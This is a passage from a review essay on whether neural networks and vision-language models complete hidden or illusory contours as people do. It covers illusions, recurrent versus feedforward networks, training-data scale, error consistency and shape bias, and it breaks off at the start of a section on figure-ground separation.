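Sonnet's negative values for the Kanizsa triangle mean it reported a triangle less often when the discs produced the illusion than when they didn't. With reasoning switched on, it reported a triangle in only about half of its answers to the real figure. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' reasoning showed that they named the illusion and its "typical" answer before answering.

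The control shows that the answer "triangle" doesn't depend on aligned edges, so it isn't evidence that these models fill in the missing edges. The models most likely give that answer because they recognise three notched discs as the Kanizsa figure. Another possible reason is that the discs lie at the corners of a triangle whichever way they face, so someone asked about a triangle might reasonably say yes. Watanabe tested no people, so how often they would say yes to these drawings is unknown. Despite failing the control, the models might still represent the illusory edge in a way that their one-word answers don't reveal.

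In the Ehrenstein tests, by contrast, Sonnet usually reported the illusion when the lines were arranged to produce it and seldom when they weren't, even after being given the true answer. Haiku's answers followed the arrangement only after it was given the true answer. Sonnet must therefore have detected something in the picture itself. It might represent an edge around the blank centre, or it might register where the lines stop and have learned that people describe such pictures as containing a disc. Watanabe acknowledges that the answers fit both explanations.

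## Whether completion comes from training data or from feedback connections

Networks vary widely in whether they complete an edge across a gap. Some researchers attribute this to feedback and sideways connections, which let a network revise its first response to a picture, while others attribute it to the training images. The evidence for feedback is older, and much of it comes from experiments on people.

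### Why timing points to feedback

Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, asked 21 people to sort pictures into animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles. Some pictures showed a whole object and others showed only randomly chosen parts of one. People were right 80 per cent of the time when about 35 per cent of the object was visible, and 59 per cent of the time when about 10 per cent was visible. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

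On some trials, a patch of high-contrast noise appeared in the same place between 25 and 150 milliseconds after the picture, a technique called backward masking. By then the first sweep of signals through the visual cortex is already under way, so the noise should mainly interrupt later processing. The mask lowered accuracy for whole objects only at the shortest delays, but it severely lowered accuracy for partial objects at delays of up to 100 milliseconds. The same thing happened when a black surface covered the objects, and when the objects were invented shapes the participants had never seen.

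Brain recordings fit this pattern. Tang and his co-workers had previously recorded from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients and found that the signals distinguishing object categories came about 50 milliseconds later for partial objects. Masking also tended to impair recognition more for pictures that produced later signals, although the correlation was weak (0.37). *Beyond core object recognition* reports a similar result from magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Masking made objects harder to decode from these signals between 185 and 237 milliseconds, but only when the objects were partly hidden.

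A delay shows that people need more processing for partial objects, but the extra processing could be feedback or a longer forward route. The masking results are ambiguous too. Silverstein (2015), in *A computational investigation of feedforward and feedback processing in metacontrast backward masking*, simulated the visual cortex and concluded that a mask may both interrupt feedback and suppress the picture's signals on their way forward. *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion*, a review, describes more direct evidence from recordings of individual neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and V2, the next area. Neurons in V2 responded to occluded objects 30 milliseconds before those in V1, which is the order that feedback from V2 would produce.

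### How a recurrent layer restores a partial pattern

Tang and colleagues then fitted a classifier to AlexNet's activations for whole objects and tested it on the partial ones. When less than 40 per cent of the object was visible, AlexNet did significantly worse than people. Fine-tuning it on all 325 whole objects didn't help at low visibility, and several deeper feedforward networks also did worse than people.

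The next step was to connect all 4,096 units in one of AlexNet's last layers to one another. This made the layer a Hopfield network, a kind of memory that John Hopfield described in 1982. Its weights make each stored pattern stable, so activity that starts close to one moves towards it.

Suppose a network has five units, and a fully visible table produces the pattern (+1, +1, +1, −1, −1). To store this pattern, a designer gives each connection a weight of +1 if its two units have the same value and −1 if they have different values. Now suppose a cloth covers part of the table and the third unit takes the wrong value, giving (+1, +1, −1, −1, −1).

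1. Each unit multiplies the value of every other unit by the weight of the connection between them, and adds up the results.
2. For the third unit, the sum is (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) + (−1 × −1) = 4. This is positive, so the unit switches to +1.
3. For the first unit, the sum is (1 × 1) + (1 × −1) + (−1 × −1) + (−1 × −1) = 2, so it stays at +1. The other three units also keep their values.
4. The pattern now matches the stored one, and further steps leave it unchanged.

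A network that stores a single pattern recovers it in one step. Tang's network stored a pattern for every whole object, and because these patterns interfere with one another, it needed many more steps. At first, its activations for partial chairs were mixed in with those for other partial objects. By the sixteenth step, they largely overlapped with its activations for whole chairs.

The network's final accuracy on partial objects was 57 per cent, a significant improvement on the same layer without the added connections. The network also reproduced the effect of a mask. Accuracy was 58 per cent when the researchers fed in the noise after 256 steps, but 37 per cent when they fed it in after two.

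The layer recovers a pattern typical of whole chairs, which is enough to name the object. The experiment does not show that it also recovers where the chair's hidden edge runs. The layer is therefore a model of recognition from partial information, the process that lets people identify a cat without seeing where its back is.

The comparison also doesn't show what training on partial objects could have done, because Tang and colleagues deliberately kept such objects out of all the training sets. They thought it unfair to compare networks that had seen partial objects with networks that hadn't. They did not claim that feedforward networks can never recognise partial objects and, like Funke and colleagues, they noted that a recurrent network can be turned into a feedforward one by copying each recurrent step into a new layer. In their view, the advantages of recurrence are that it needs fewer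 units and weights and that a network can run for as many steps as a picture requires.

### Following an outline step by step

To continue the front edge of a table, a network has to relate stretches of wood that are far apart. Sideways connections offer a way to do this without many layers. Linsley, Kim and colleagues tested this idea in *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* (2018), using a task called Pathfinder. Each picture contains two long dashed curves, several shorter ones as clutter, and two white circles. The network has to decide whether the circles mark the two ends of one curve or lie on different curves. The task had three versions, with curves of 6, 9 and 14 dashes and a million pictures for each.

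In the researchers' recurrent layer, each unit receives input from others up to seven positions away in every direction. Each step applies inhibition and then excitation, and training sets the strength of the connections. The layer can therefore learn to strengthen its response to dashes that line up and weaken its response to the clutter.

Because these connections are short, longer curves should need more steps. The layer needed four steps for curves of 6 dashes, six for curves of 9 and eight for curves of 14. With eight steps, its accuracy hardly fell as the curves grew longer. This single layer matched or beat every feedforward network in the study, including some with orders of magnitude more weights.

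Linsley and colleagues describe adding layers to a feedforward network as an inefficient solution, but they don't say that such a network can't do the task. Also, Pathfinder tests contour integration, not filling in.

### Predicting an edge from above

Backward connections might fill those spaces. In a theory called predictive coding, each layer tries to predict the activity of the layer below it, and the network uses the errors in these predictions to correct itself. Pang, Biggs O'May and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours*, built a three-layer network of this kind and tested it on Kanizsa squares. At each step, a typical layer's new activity is the sum of four terms:

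- 0.2 × the input from the layer below
- 0.1 × the prediction from the layer above
- 0.7 × its own current activity
- −0.1 × a correction, which pushes the layer towards predicting the layer below more accurately

Suppose a unit represents an edge in the gap between two discs. The blank paper gives it no input from below, but the layer above keeps predicting an edge with a strength of 1. If we ignore the correction, the unit's activity is 0.10 after one step, 0.17 after two and 0.22 after three, and it levels off at 0.33. If a real line in the gap supplied an input of 1 from below, the activity would level off at 1, so in this simplified case feedback alone produces an edge a third as strong as a real one.

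The network first learned to reconstruct small natural photographs, then to tell drawn squares from notched discs turned in random directions. The researchers showed it discs that formed an illusory square only after this training. It classified these as squares more often than feedforward versions did. It had only two possible answers, so it may have chosen "square" just because the aligned discs looked less like the random ones. Its reconstructions of the input provide evidence about the gap between the discs, because the illusory edge appeared in their brightness.

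Pang and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure and found that the illusion in this small network depended on both the feedback and the earlier training on photographs. The feedback carried a prediction down to the gap, and learning from photographs presumably made the prediction useful. Adding the same kind of feedback to VGG, a deeper network, also produced the illusion.

A more recent feedback network, ICPNet, was tested on a different illusory contour, the abutting grating, in which two sets of parallel lines meet but are offset, and people see an edge where the lines stop. *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which networks learn ordinary handwritten digits and then have to recognise digits drawn only with such gratings. An earlier study had found that most of 109 networks did little better than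 guessing. ICPNet has four stages modelled on areas of the visual cortex, with feedback from each stage to the one before, and its designers report notable gains over other leading models.

The gains are hard to credit to feedback alone. ICPNet also processes the image at several scales, which its designers found essential, and it trains on a second task of reproducing the edges found by another network. That second task changes the training data, or at least what the network has to learn from it.

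ICPNet's designers also criticise Pang's model for averaging the outputs of nine networks to produce its answer, but this looks like a misreading. Pang and colleagues trained nine copies from different starting points and averaged their test results, a routine way to check that a finding doesn't depend on a single run.

### A thousand networks and twelve kinds of object

The main case for training data comes from Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*. They took photographs of everyday objects in 12 categories, such as bananas, shovels and sewing machines, and replaced each object's outline with fragments. At the 100 per cent level, a picture contained as many fragments as would fit along the outline without overlapping, and eight lower levels went down to 12 per cent. Half of the 50 participants saw outlines made of short line segments,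 which show the direction of the edge, and the other half saw dots, which don't.

Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and the participant chose one of the 12 categories. Masks in Tang's experiment impaired performance at delays of up to 100 milliseconds, so this one probably came too late to stop most of the recurrent processing.

The researchers tested 1,038 networks on the same task, though the paper's breakdown by network design adds up to only 932. They tested 621 of these zero-shot, by mapping the networks' ImageNet labels to the 12 categories. For the decoder-fit test, they trained the decoders on 120 new fragmented pictures at each level.

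Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of fragments. If *x* is the percentage of fragments shown and ln is the natural logarithm, the fitted lines are:

- people: 0.29 ln(*x*) − 0.51
- zero-shot networks: 0.04 ln(*x*) − 0.03
- decoder-fit networks: 0.09 ln(*x*) + 0.03

At 35 per cent, ln(*x*) is about 3.56, which gives people a score of 1.03 − 0.51 = 0.52. The other values are calculated in the same way. Guessing would score 0.08.

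| Fragments shown | People | Zero-shot networks | Decoder-fit networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 35% | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 100% | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.44 |

The paper's summary describes the models at 35 per cent as "barely above chance even with decoder adaptation". This is fair for the zero-shot networks but not for the decoder-fit ones, whose fitted accuracy is four times chance and two thirds of the human figure. With very few fragments, the decoder-fit networks did about as well as people, but they gained less from additional fragments. Doubling the number of fragments adds about 20 percentage points to human accuracy, 6 to that of the decoder-fit networks and 3 to that of the zero-shot ones.

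Zero-shot failure on fragmented objects also comes partly from difficulty with line drawings, even when they have no gaps. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2024) tested 14 networks zero-shot in an earlier version of the experiment, reported in *Current DNNs are Unable to Integrate Visual Information Across Object Discontinuities*. The networks identified 90 per cent of the colour photographs but only 51 per cent of the unbroken outlines.

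### What integration bias measures

Lonnqvist and colleagues define integration bias as accuracy on segments minus accuracy on dots. A network that identifies 60 per cent of the segment pictures and 50 per cent of the dot pictures has an integration bias of 10 points. They reason that segments are easier to join into a contour than dots, so an observer who joins neighbouring fragments should benefit more from segments than one who does not.

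People did better with segments by 1.96 standard deviations, compared with 1.55 for the decoder-fit networks and 0.84 for the zero-shot ones. Networks with a larger advantage for segments were also more accurate overall, and the researchers conclude that contour integration underlies human-like recognition.

A weakness of the measure is that a network could do better with segments than with dots without joining them, because a segment also shows which way the edge runs at that point. For example, the network could learn that bananas have many gently sloping edges and cups have many vertical ones. Turning each segment out of line with its neighbours would show whether alignment matters, but the experiment had no such condition. The correlation between bias and accuracy is also partly automatic, because a network that guesses on both kinds of picture has chance-level accuracy and no bias.

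The research group has become more cautious. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, report on the same numbers of people and networks as in the 2025 paper, but conclude that networks show human-like contour integration only at coarse scales. They describe this ability as "seemingly independent" of how well a network recognises objects in general, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 paper's title.

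### How much the size of the training set explains

In the 2025 paper, accuracy correlated strongly (0.81) with the number of images in a decoder-fit network's training set. The sets ranged from about 500 images to 5 billion, and only networks with the largest sets began to approach human accuracy. Accuracy correlated less with computation per image (0.33). When the researchers included all the factors in one statistical model, a network's design mattered little on average. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, transformers averaged 31 per cent accuracy and convolutional networks 32.

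Integration bias also rose with the size of the training set (correlation 0.59). Lonnqvist and colleagues infer that networks can learn contour integration from enough images and do not need sideways connections in early layers to do so. The second inference follows if integration bias measures contour integration, because many of the networks that showed the bias were feedforward.

The first point needs more care, because most of the largest networks came from other laboratories, which varied many things at once. Networks trained on billions of images also tend to have more weights and train for longer, and many learn from captions instead of category labels. Web image collections probably also contain more drawings, logos and diagrams than ImageNet does, and these might help with fragmented outlines more than the number of images would.

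For the smaller training sets, the evidence is better than a correlation, because the researchers trained 514 networks themselves and chose how many images each one saw. But networks with more images generally also adjusted their weights more times. Most made 100 passes through their images in batches of 512, so a network with 500 images made about 100 adjustments, while one with the full 1.28 million ImageNet photographs made about 250,000. The paper's measure of computation covers a single image, so it doesn't capture this difference. Poorly trained networks are also bad at recognising anything, with or without gaps.

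The survey also didn't test feedback very thoroughly. CORnet-S was the only recurrent design, with 30 of the decoder-fit networks. Its average accuracy over all conditions, including whole outlines and colour photographs, was 29 per cent, about the same as AlexNet's 30 and about half the human average of 59. CORnet-S passes its activity through the same block of layers several times, but it has nothing like the sideways connections in Linsley's layer or the predictions in Pang's, so its poor score is little evidence for or against either.

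#### Training on fragments

A more direct test is to change the training images and keep the network the same. Lonnqvist and colleagues added fragmented versions of the ImageNet pictures to ResNet-18's training. The networks became better at recognising fragmented objects and acquired an integration bias. They also relied on shape more than a larger network trained on pictures with altered textures did. The benefit came from the fragments, since adding unbroken outlines to the training had little effect.

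Accuracy on colour photographs fell slightly in the networks that had improved. Their improvement is still causal evidence for the learning view, as is the masked autoencoder whose completions got worse after training on texforms, because in both cases the training pictures changed while the design stayed the same. But training a network on fragmented outlines gives it practice at the test, which people had no obvious need for.

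#### GPT-4o and newer models

The best zero-shot result came from GPT-4o, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in May 2024. It received the same instructions as the participants, and its accuracy was almost indistinguishable from theirs. This is strong evidence that some artificial networks can recognise fragmented objects.

GPT-4o's result is much weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI hasn't published the size of the model's training set or its design details, so the result can't be attributed to data, scale or anything else. GPT-4o also produces its answers through language, so it does more processing after the image than a classifier does. Far more capable vision-language models have appeared since 2024, but their results on these pictures don't seem to have been published, and the 2026 abstract doesn't mention any.

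### Depth as a substitute for feedback

If completion depended on training data and not on network design, adding feedback connections should bring no particular benefit. Two recent studies come close to this result, but both suggest that the amount of processing explains it.

*Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025) compared 15 networks on pictures of objects with parts covered or deleted, clutter in the background, or scrambled detail. Some networks were feedforward, and others were recurrent, with sideways connections, backward connections or both. The recurrent networks did better than the small feedforward networks they were based on, but they also had more weights. Once the researchers controlled for the number of weights, recurrence had no significant effect. The most accurate network, VGG16, is large, deep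 and entirely feedforward. A comparison of 15 networks should have revealed a large benefit from recurrence but could easily have missed a modest one.

In *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) trained 23 network designs to name two overlapping items of clothing, with 50 to 75 per cent of the back item covered. The number of weights predicted accuracy only weakly, and less well than computational depth, which for a recurrent network is the number of layers plus the number of repeated steps. Recurrent networks were more accurate than feedforward ones with the same number of layers, but a feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers did nearly as well as the best recurrent network.

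The deep network might have learned to imitate recurrence by repeating the same calculation in successive layers. To check, the researchers forced some layers to share their weights, as the steps of a recurrent network do. Accuracy fell slightly, which suggests that the unrestricted network was doing something other than imitating recurrence.

These results conflict with Tang's, perhaps partly because Kang's networks were trained on covered objects and Tang's were not. A network trained on covered objects may have less need of a mechanism for restoring them. But Maniquet's networks, like Tang's, weren't trained on covered objects, so training can't explain the whole difference.

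#### Using the cover to explain the gap

Kang's study also found that recurrent networks usually named the hidden item at the back more accurately when they first had to name the item in front. Recurrent networks that named the hidden item first did worse than those that began with the item in front. By contrast, feedforward networks, which named both items at once, did slightly worse on the hidden item than networks that had to name only that one.

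Peters and Kriegeskorte's account of backward connections would predict this effect, because in it the covering item explains the missing edge. To test whether the networks used the item in front, the researchers let a network process one picture for a single step, then replaced its internal activity with activity from a picture that had a different item in front. The network became worse at naming the item at the back, even though that item hadn't changed.

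People showed a similar effect. When they saw the covering item by itself beforehand, they identified the covered one 76.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent after seeing an unrelated item. They also responded about 40 milliseconds faster. The experiment took place online, and only 41 of 182 participants passed the checks on attention and response time.

Even this effect doesn't require feedback. Kang and colleagues built feedforward networks that named the front item at an earlier layer and the covered item at a later one. These networks did better on the covered item than networks with the reverse order. The benefit comes from identifying the front item first, and recurrent connections, which are plentiful in the brain, are a convenient way to do that.

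### An experiment that would separate the two

To find out how much training data and feedback connections each contribute, researchers would have to vary the network's design and its training images independently. They could train a feedforward network, a recurrent network, and a feedforward copy of the recurrent network with a separate layer for each step. All three would have to use the same amount of computation and receive the same number of weight updates. Each would learn from training sets of several sizes, with covered objects either common or rare.

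The test should include segments turned out of line, to check that networks are joining fragments and not just responding to their directions. It should also measure where networks place the hidden edge, as the dot experiment did with people. A decoder could estimate that position from a network's activations, and applying the same decoder to an untrained network would serve as a control.

If the learning view is right, the three kinds of network should improve together as they are trained on more images and more suitable ones, and end up about equally good. If feedback matters, the recurrent network should need fewer images to reach the same accuracy, and its advantage should be largest when the gaps are wide or the shapes unfamiliar. Stopping it after one or two steps should reduce its accuracy most on those images, as a mask does in people. If the copy with separate layers does just as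 well from the same images, the benefit would come from the number of processing steps. Pang's study comes closest to this comparison so far, since it varied both feedback and training on photographs, but it tested only one kind of illusory figure.

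## Whether matching human accuracy means seeing as people do

A network that is as accurate as people could still get different pictures wrong. If a person and a network each correctly name 80 out of 100 partly covered objects, they may have missed the same 20 or two entirely different sets. Missing different pictures would suggest that they rely on different information, even though their scores are equal.

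### How to tell whether two observers make the same mistakes

Counting how often two observers agree isn't enough, because accurate observers agree on most pictures anyway. Error consistency measures how far they err on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced it in 2020 for comparing networks with people, adapting a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

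κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated. A κ of 0 means their errors overlap only as much as they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

For example, one observer might be right on 90 per cent of the pictures and another on 75 per cent. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675 of the pictures and both wrong on 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025, so their expected agreement is 0.70. If they agree on 0.76 of the pictures, κ is (0.76 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.20. In a set of 200 pictures, both would then be wrong on 11, compared with 5 if their errors were unrelated.

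These two observers could never reach a κ of 1, because that requires equal accuracy. Even if the better one failed only on pictures that the other also missed, they would agree on 85% of the pictures, and κ would be 0.50. The measure also doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a network mistakes it for a truck, they count as agreeing, so finding which objects each confuses under occlusion takes a separate analysis.

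### Forty-five models and ten people

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, August 2026) applied this measure to 45 models. It reused black silhouettes from a 2019 study by Geirhos and colleagues, along with ten people's answers. Each person and each model assigned each of 80 silhouettes to one of 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck.

Fifteen of the models were image networks, which were tested with a fitted decoder. The other 30 were vision-language models, which answered a written question zero-shot. Of these 30, 23 were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

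People were right 71.9 per cent of the time on average, and 34 of the 45 models did better. The average κ between two people was 0.489. Only four models reached that level, all of them more accurate than people. The table gives those four and a selection of the others. (CLIP and SigLIP are networks trained on captioned pictures, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer trained on labels.)

| Observer | Accuracy | κ with people | Gave the most common human answer |
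|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 | 86.5% |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 | 73.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 | 71.3% |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 | 68.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 76.2% | 0.218 | 66.2% |

GPT-5.5 and ViT-B/16 were equally accurate, but GPT-5.5's κ was more than twice as high. Claude Opus 4.6 named 62 silhouettes correctly and gave the most common human answer to 65, so it must have made some of the mistakes people typically make. SigLIP named 67 correctly but gave the most common human answer to only 60.

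The count of four understates how human-like the models are. The threshold of 0.489 is an average, and κ between pairs of people varied widely, from 0.150 to 0.812. Each model's κ compares it with all ten people together, so a fairer benchmark is one person's κ with the other nine, which ranged from 0.313 to 0.616. By this benchmark, 34 of the 45 models were at least as consistent with the group as its least typical member, including every model in the table except ViT-B/16.

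Eighty pictures are also too few to rank the leading models reliably. Athreya and Malladi claim that Claude Opus 4.6 matches human consistency, not that it exceeds it.

Later models were not always more human-like. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 both had a much lower κ than 4.6. Athreya and Malladi attribute such differences to how developers train their models. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it, just as they can't for GPT-4o. The results give only mixed support to the view that networks' errors become more human as training improves.

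Resembling people on one task also didn't guarantee resembling them on another. In one test, models picked the odd one out in 500 sets of three objects and were scored on how often they chose the same object as most people. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 40 per cent, compared with the 39 per cent a model would have scored by always choosing the position that was most often right.

The silhouettes test shape recognition more than completion, although Athreya and Malladi present them as a test of closure. A filled silhouette has a complete outline, so an observer doesn't have to infer any missing edge.

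### Texture bias

Researchers had been looking for differences between people and networks with similar scores for years before anyone tested these models. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. They used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People mostly identified the objects by shape, while most networks identified them by texture.

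The usual measure, shape bias, is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. It can be misleading because it leaves out all other answers. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) had already run a similar test, filling 40 silhouettes with the textures of other objects. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for five pictures and the texture for four. That would be a shape bias of 56 per cent, although the first choice matched neither for the other 31 pictures.

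Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, make the related objection that shape bias rises when a network gets better at using shape, but also when it merely gets worse at using texture. They found that training on pictures with altered textures raised shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on a more direct test of how networks use shape, described below.

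### Whether networks notice how the parts fit together

"Shape" can mean a local feature, such as the curve of a camel's hump, or the way the hump, neck and legs fit together. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained on photographs become sensitive to small differences in shape and to non-accidental properties, and that these networks could explain people's judgements about shape in several sets of pictures. Baker and colleagues accepted that networks use some shape information, but suspected that it was all local.

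Their own results with plain silhouettes were middling. VGG-19's top five choices, out of 1,000 categories, included the correct name for 20 of 40 black silhouettes, but for only seven when the same shapes were white on black and two of 40 when they were drawn outlines. ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, got 74 per cent of Athreya and Malladi's silhouettes right, but it was probably helped by having a fitted decoder and only 16 categories, so newer networks don't necessarily recognise silhouettes much better than VGG-19 did.

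To separate local from global shape, Baker and colleagues made two altered versions of six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly. In one version, they rearranged the parts, which kept most of the local edges but destroyed the overall shape. In the other, they kept the overall shape but gave it a saw-toothed edge. Ten people saw the rearranged silhouettes and another ten saw the saw-toothed ones, mixed in with ordinary silhouettes.

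| Picture | People, one second | People, unlimited time | VGG-19, correct name in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 23% | 37% | 5 of 6 |
| Edge made jagged | 92% | 97% | 0 of 6 |

VGG-19 classified all six original silhouettes correctly but often mistook the jagged versions for curly-haired dogs such as poodles. The jagged edges hardly affected people, so the network must have been using the outline very differently.

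The results for the rearranged pictures are harder to interpret. Every participant remarked that these objects weren't real examples of the things they had been made from, so some may have recognised the pieces of a violin without being willing to call them a violin. The network's output had no equivalent of that reservation. The network also had five chances to name each object, while people wrote down one answer.

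Six pictures and one network are too few to justify the paper's conclusion that such networks have "no access to global object shapes". On average, VGG-19 gave the correct name 2.26 times as much probability when the parts were in place, so their arrangement might have had some influence, although rearranging them also damaged some local edges. Jarvers and Neumann (2023) point out in *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* that results from other studies also conflicted.

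#### Animals with the lower half reversed

In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) rearranged objects in a more uniform way. They cut animal silhouettes across the middle, flipped the lower half left to right and rejoined the halves. The resulting "Frankenstein" animal keeps nearly all of its original outline, but its front legs are below its tail.

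According to *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox of psychological tests for networks, people did much worse with these animals than with whole ones, while networks did about equally well with both. York University's press release *Even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing* (2022) reports that changes meant to make the networks more brain-like did not make them sensitive to the arrangement. None of the networks accurately predicted people's answers on individual trials.

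This test avoids some of the problems with the six silhouettes but has its own limits. Doshi and colleagues note that flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and that black silhouettes can hide subtle differences in how the parts are arranged. Elder suspected that networks would have to learn a range of tasks beyond naming categories before they became as sensitive to configuration as people are.

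#### Two objects made from the same pieces

Later results with differently trained networks are consistent with Elder's suggestion. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks on visual anagrams, which are pairs of computer-generated pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network that only registers which pieces are present can't name both animals.

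The score is the percentage of pairs for which a network classifies both pictures correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would get both right about 1.2 per cent of the time. The highest-scoring networks came close to human performance. All were vision transformers trained either without labels or on captioned pictures.

Models with similar accuracy on photographs can perform very differently on the anagrams. A vision transformer trained on labels classified 76.4 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, and a SigLIP transformer of the same size classified 75.0 per cent. On the anagrams, the first scored 23.6 per cent and SigLIP scored 77.8 per cent.

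A network might rely on a shortcut, the new edges that form where neighbouring pieces meet. To check, Doshi and colleagues tested BagNets, networks that can use only patches of an image at most 33 pixels wide. The best BagNet classified 61 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly but only 5.5 per cent of the anagram pairs, so the edges between pieces were evidently not enough.

The researchers also altered DINOv2, a transformer trained on unlabelled images, which had scored 61 per cent on the anagrams. Its score fell sharply when they restricted one of its middle layers so that each image patch could use information only from patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when they blocked only the nearby patches. DINOv2 therefore needs information from distant parts of an image to recognise these objects, as an observer sensitive to the arrangement of the parts would.

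Style may explain part of the difference between networks, since the anagrams look like paintings in black on grey, which are probably more common in web collections than in ImageNet. But Doshi and colleagues also found that in the final layers of ResNet-50, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces produced more similar activations than two wolves made from different pieces. The opposite was true in a high-scoring network, which suggests that its activations depended more on the arrangement than on the pieces.

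Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *When Models See Wholes*, report that the high-scoring networks keep information about each patch's position in their deeper layers and adjust each patch's representation according to context from distant parts of the image. The 2022 finding therefore still holds for ordinary image classifiers, but no longer for neural networks in general. However, the anagrams show every part of the object, so a high score on them is not evidence of visual completion.

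### Relations that have nothing to do with particular shapes

A person who can tell whether two tables are the same shape can also tell whether two clouds are. In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) tested whether AlexNet and ResNet-50, both already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, could learn abstract relations such as sameness of shape.

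The first was the same-different task, over which Funke and colleagues had disagreed with Serre's group. The researchers made 20,000 pictures of paired outlines from 20 shapes and withheld a fifth of the pictures for testing. AlexNet reached 54 per cent accuracy, close to chance, when they trained only its last layer, and 82 per cent when they trained every layer. But its accuracy fell to near chance with shapes that had not appeared in training, so it had not learned the general idea of "same".

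In the enclosure task, the network had to decide whether a dot lay inside or outside the only closed figure in a picture full of stray contour fragments. This resembles the dot task that measured where people see a hidden edge, but here the whole edge was visible. The network's best accuracy was 74 per cent, and about 66 per cent with two new kinds of shape. Further tests indicated that the network was not using enclosure even when it answered correctly.

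In the third task, one of two polygons contained a dot, and the answer depended on whether that polygon had more sides than the other. The networks learned this for polygons with 3 to 5 sides but were at chance for those with 6 to 10. People learned all three relations from relatively few examples and easily applied them to new shapes.

The two networks that Baker, Garrigan and colleagues tested were already old in 2023, so these results are weak evidence about current vision-language models.

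### Whether human-like errors matter to someone who needs correct answers

Some users want a model to make the same errors people do. Athreya and Malladi, for example, are interested in models that check charts on behalf of human readers. If a chart would mislead people, a model that reads it correctly won't help find the problem.

Most users want the right answer, and for them, copying human mistakes would make a system worse. SigLIP's κ is low partly because it correctly named silhouettes that most people got wrong. That isn't a drawback for a furniture shop that uses a network to sort photographs.

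Making different errors can even be an advantage when a person and a network check each other's work. The two observers in the worked example, with a κ of 0.20, would both be wrong on 5.5 per cent of pictures. If their errors were unrelated, that would fall to 2.5 per cent, and more of their errors would show up as disagreements, which would give someone a reason to look again.

The main counterargument is that accuracy describes only the kind of picture in the test. VGG-19 classified six silhouettes correctly but failed on all six when their edges were jagged, and the first result gave no hint of the second. In York University's press release, Elder warns that networks' shortcuts may work in many cases but can be dangerous in some real applications. Doshi and colleagues provide some support for this. Across their 86 networks, those with higher anagram scores tended to recognize noisy photographs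 better (a correlation of 0.81). But the networks differed in many other ways, and sensitivity to arrangement is not the same as error consistency. Neither study shows that raising a network's κ would make it more reliable.

A user could instead test the network directly on jagged, noisy or partly covered pictures, without comparing it with people. Such tests are better evidence than κ when the user knows what conditions the network will face, but they are less useful for conditions nobody has thought of. For those, knowing that a network relies on overall shape may give some reassurance, because an object's overall shape survives many changes to its texture or the fine detail of its edges.

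Error patterns also matter to a network's supervisor, who is likely to check pictures that look difficult and trust the network on the rest. This works only if the network rarely fails on pictures that people find easy. κ doesn't measure that directly, because it falls both when a network misses easy pictures and when it succeeds on hard ones. A supervisor would learn more from the network's error rate on pictures that almost everyone names correctly.

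## Whether networks separate an object from what surrounds and covers it

Some pictures are easy for almost everyone but hard for a network because of what surrounds or covers the object. Researchers sometimes call this a failure to separate signal from background, a phrase that can refer to three different abilities.

Pixel assignment means deciding which pixels in an image belong to an object. For the table under its cloth, a system has to mark the four wooden triangles as table and everything else, including the cloth, as not table. This is the closest machine equivalent of figure-ground assignment in people.

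Discounting the cover means not mistaking the occluder's features for the object's. If a cloth covers the middle of a table, the cloth's floral pattern and curved hem are not evidence about the table's shape, and the lack of visible wood there is not a reason to doubt that there is a table.

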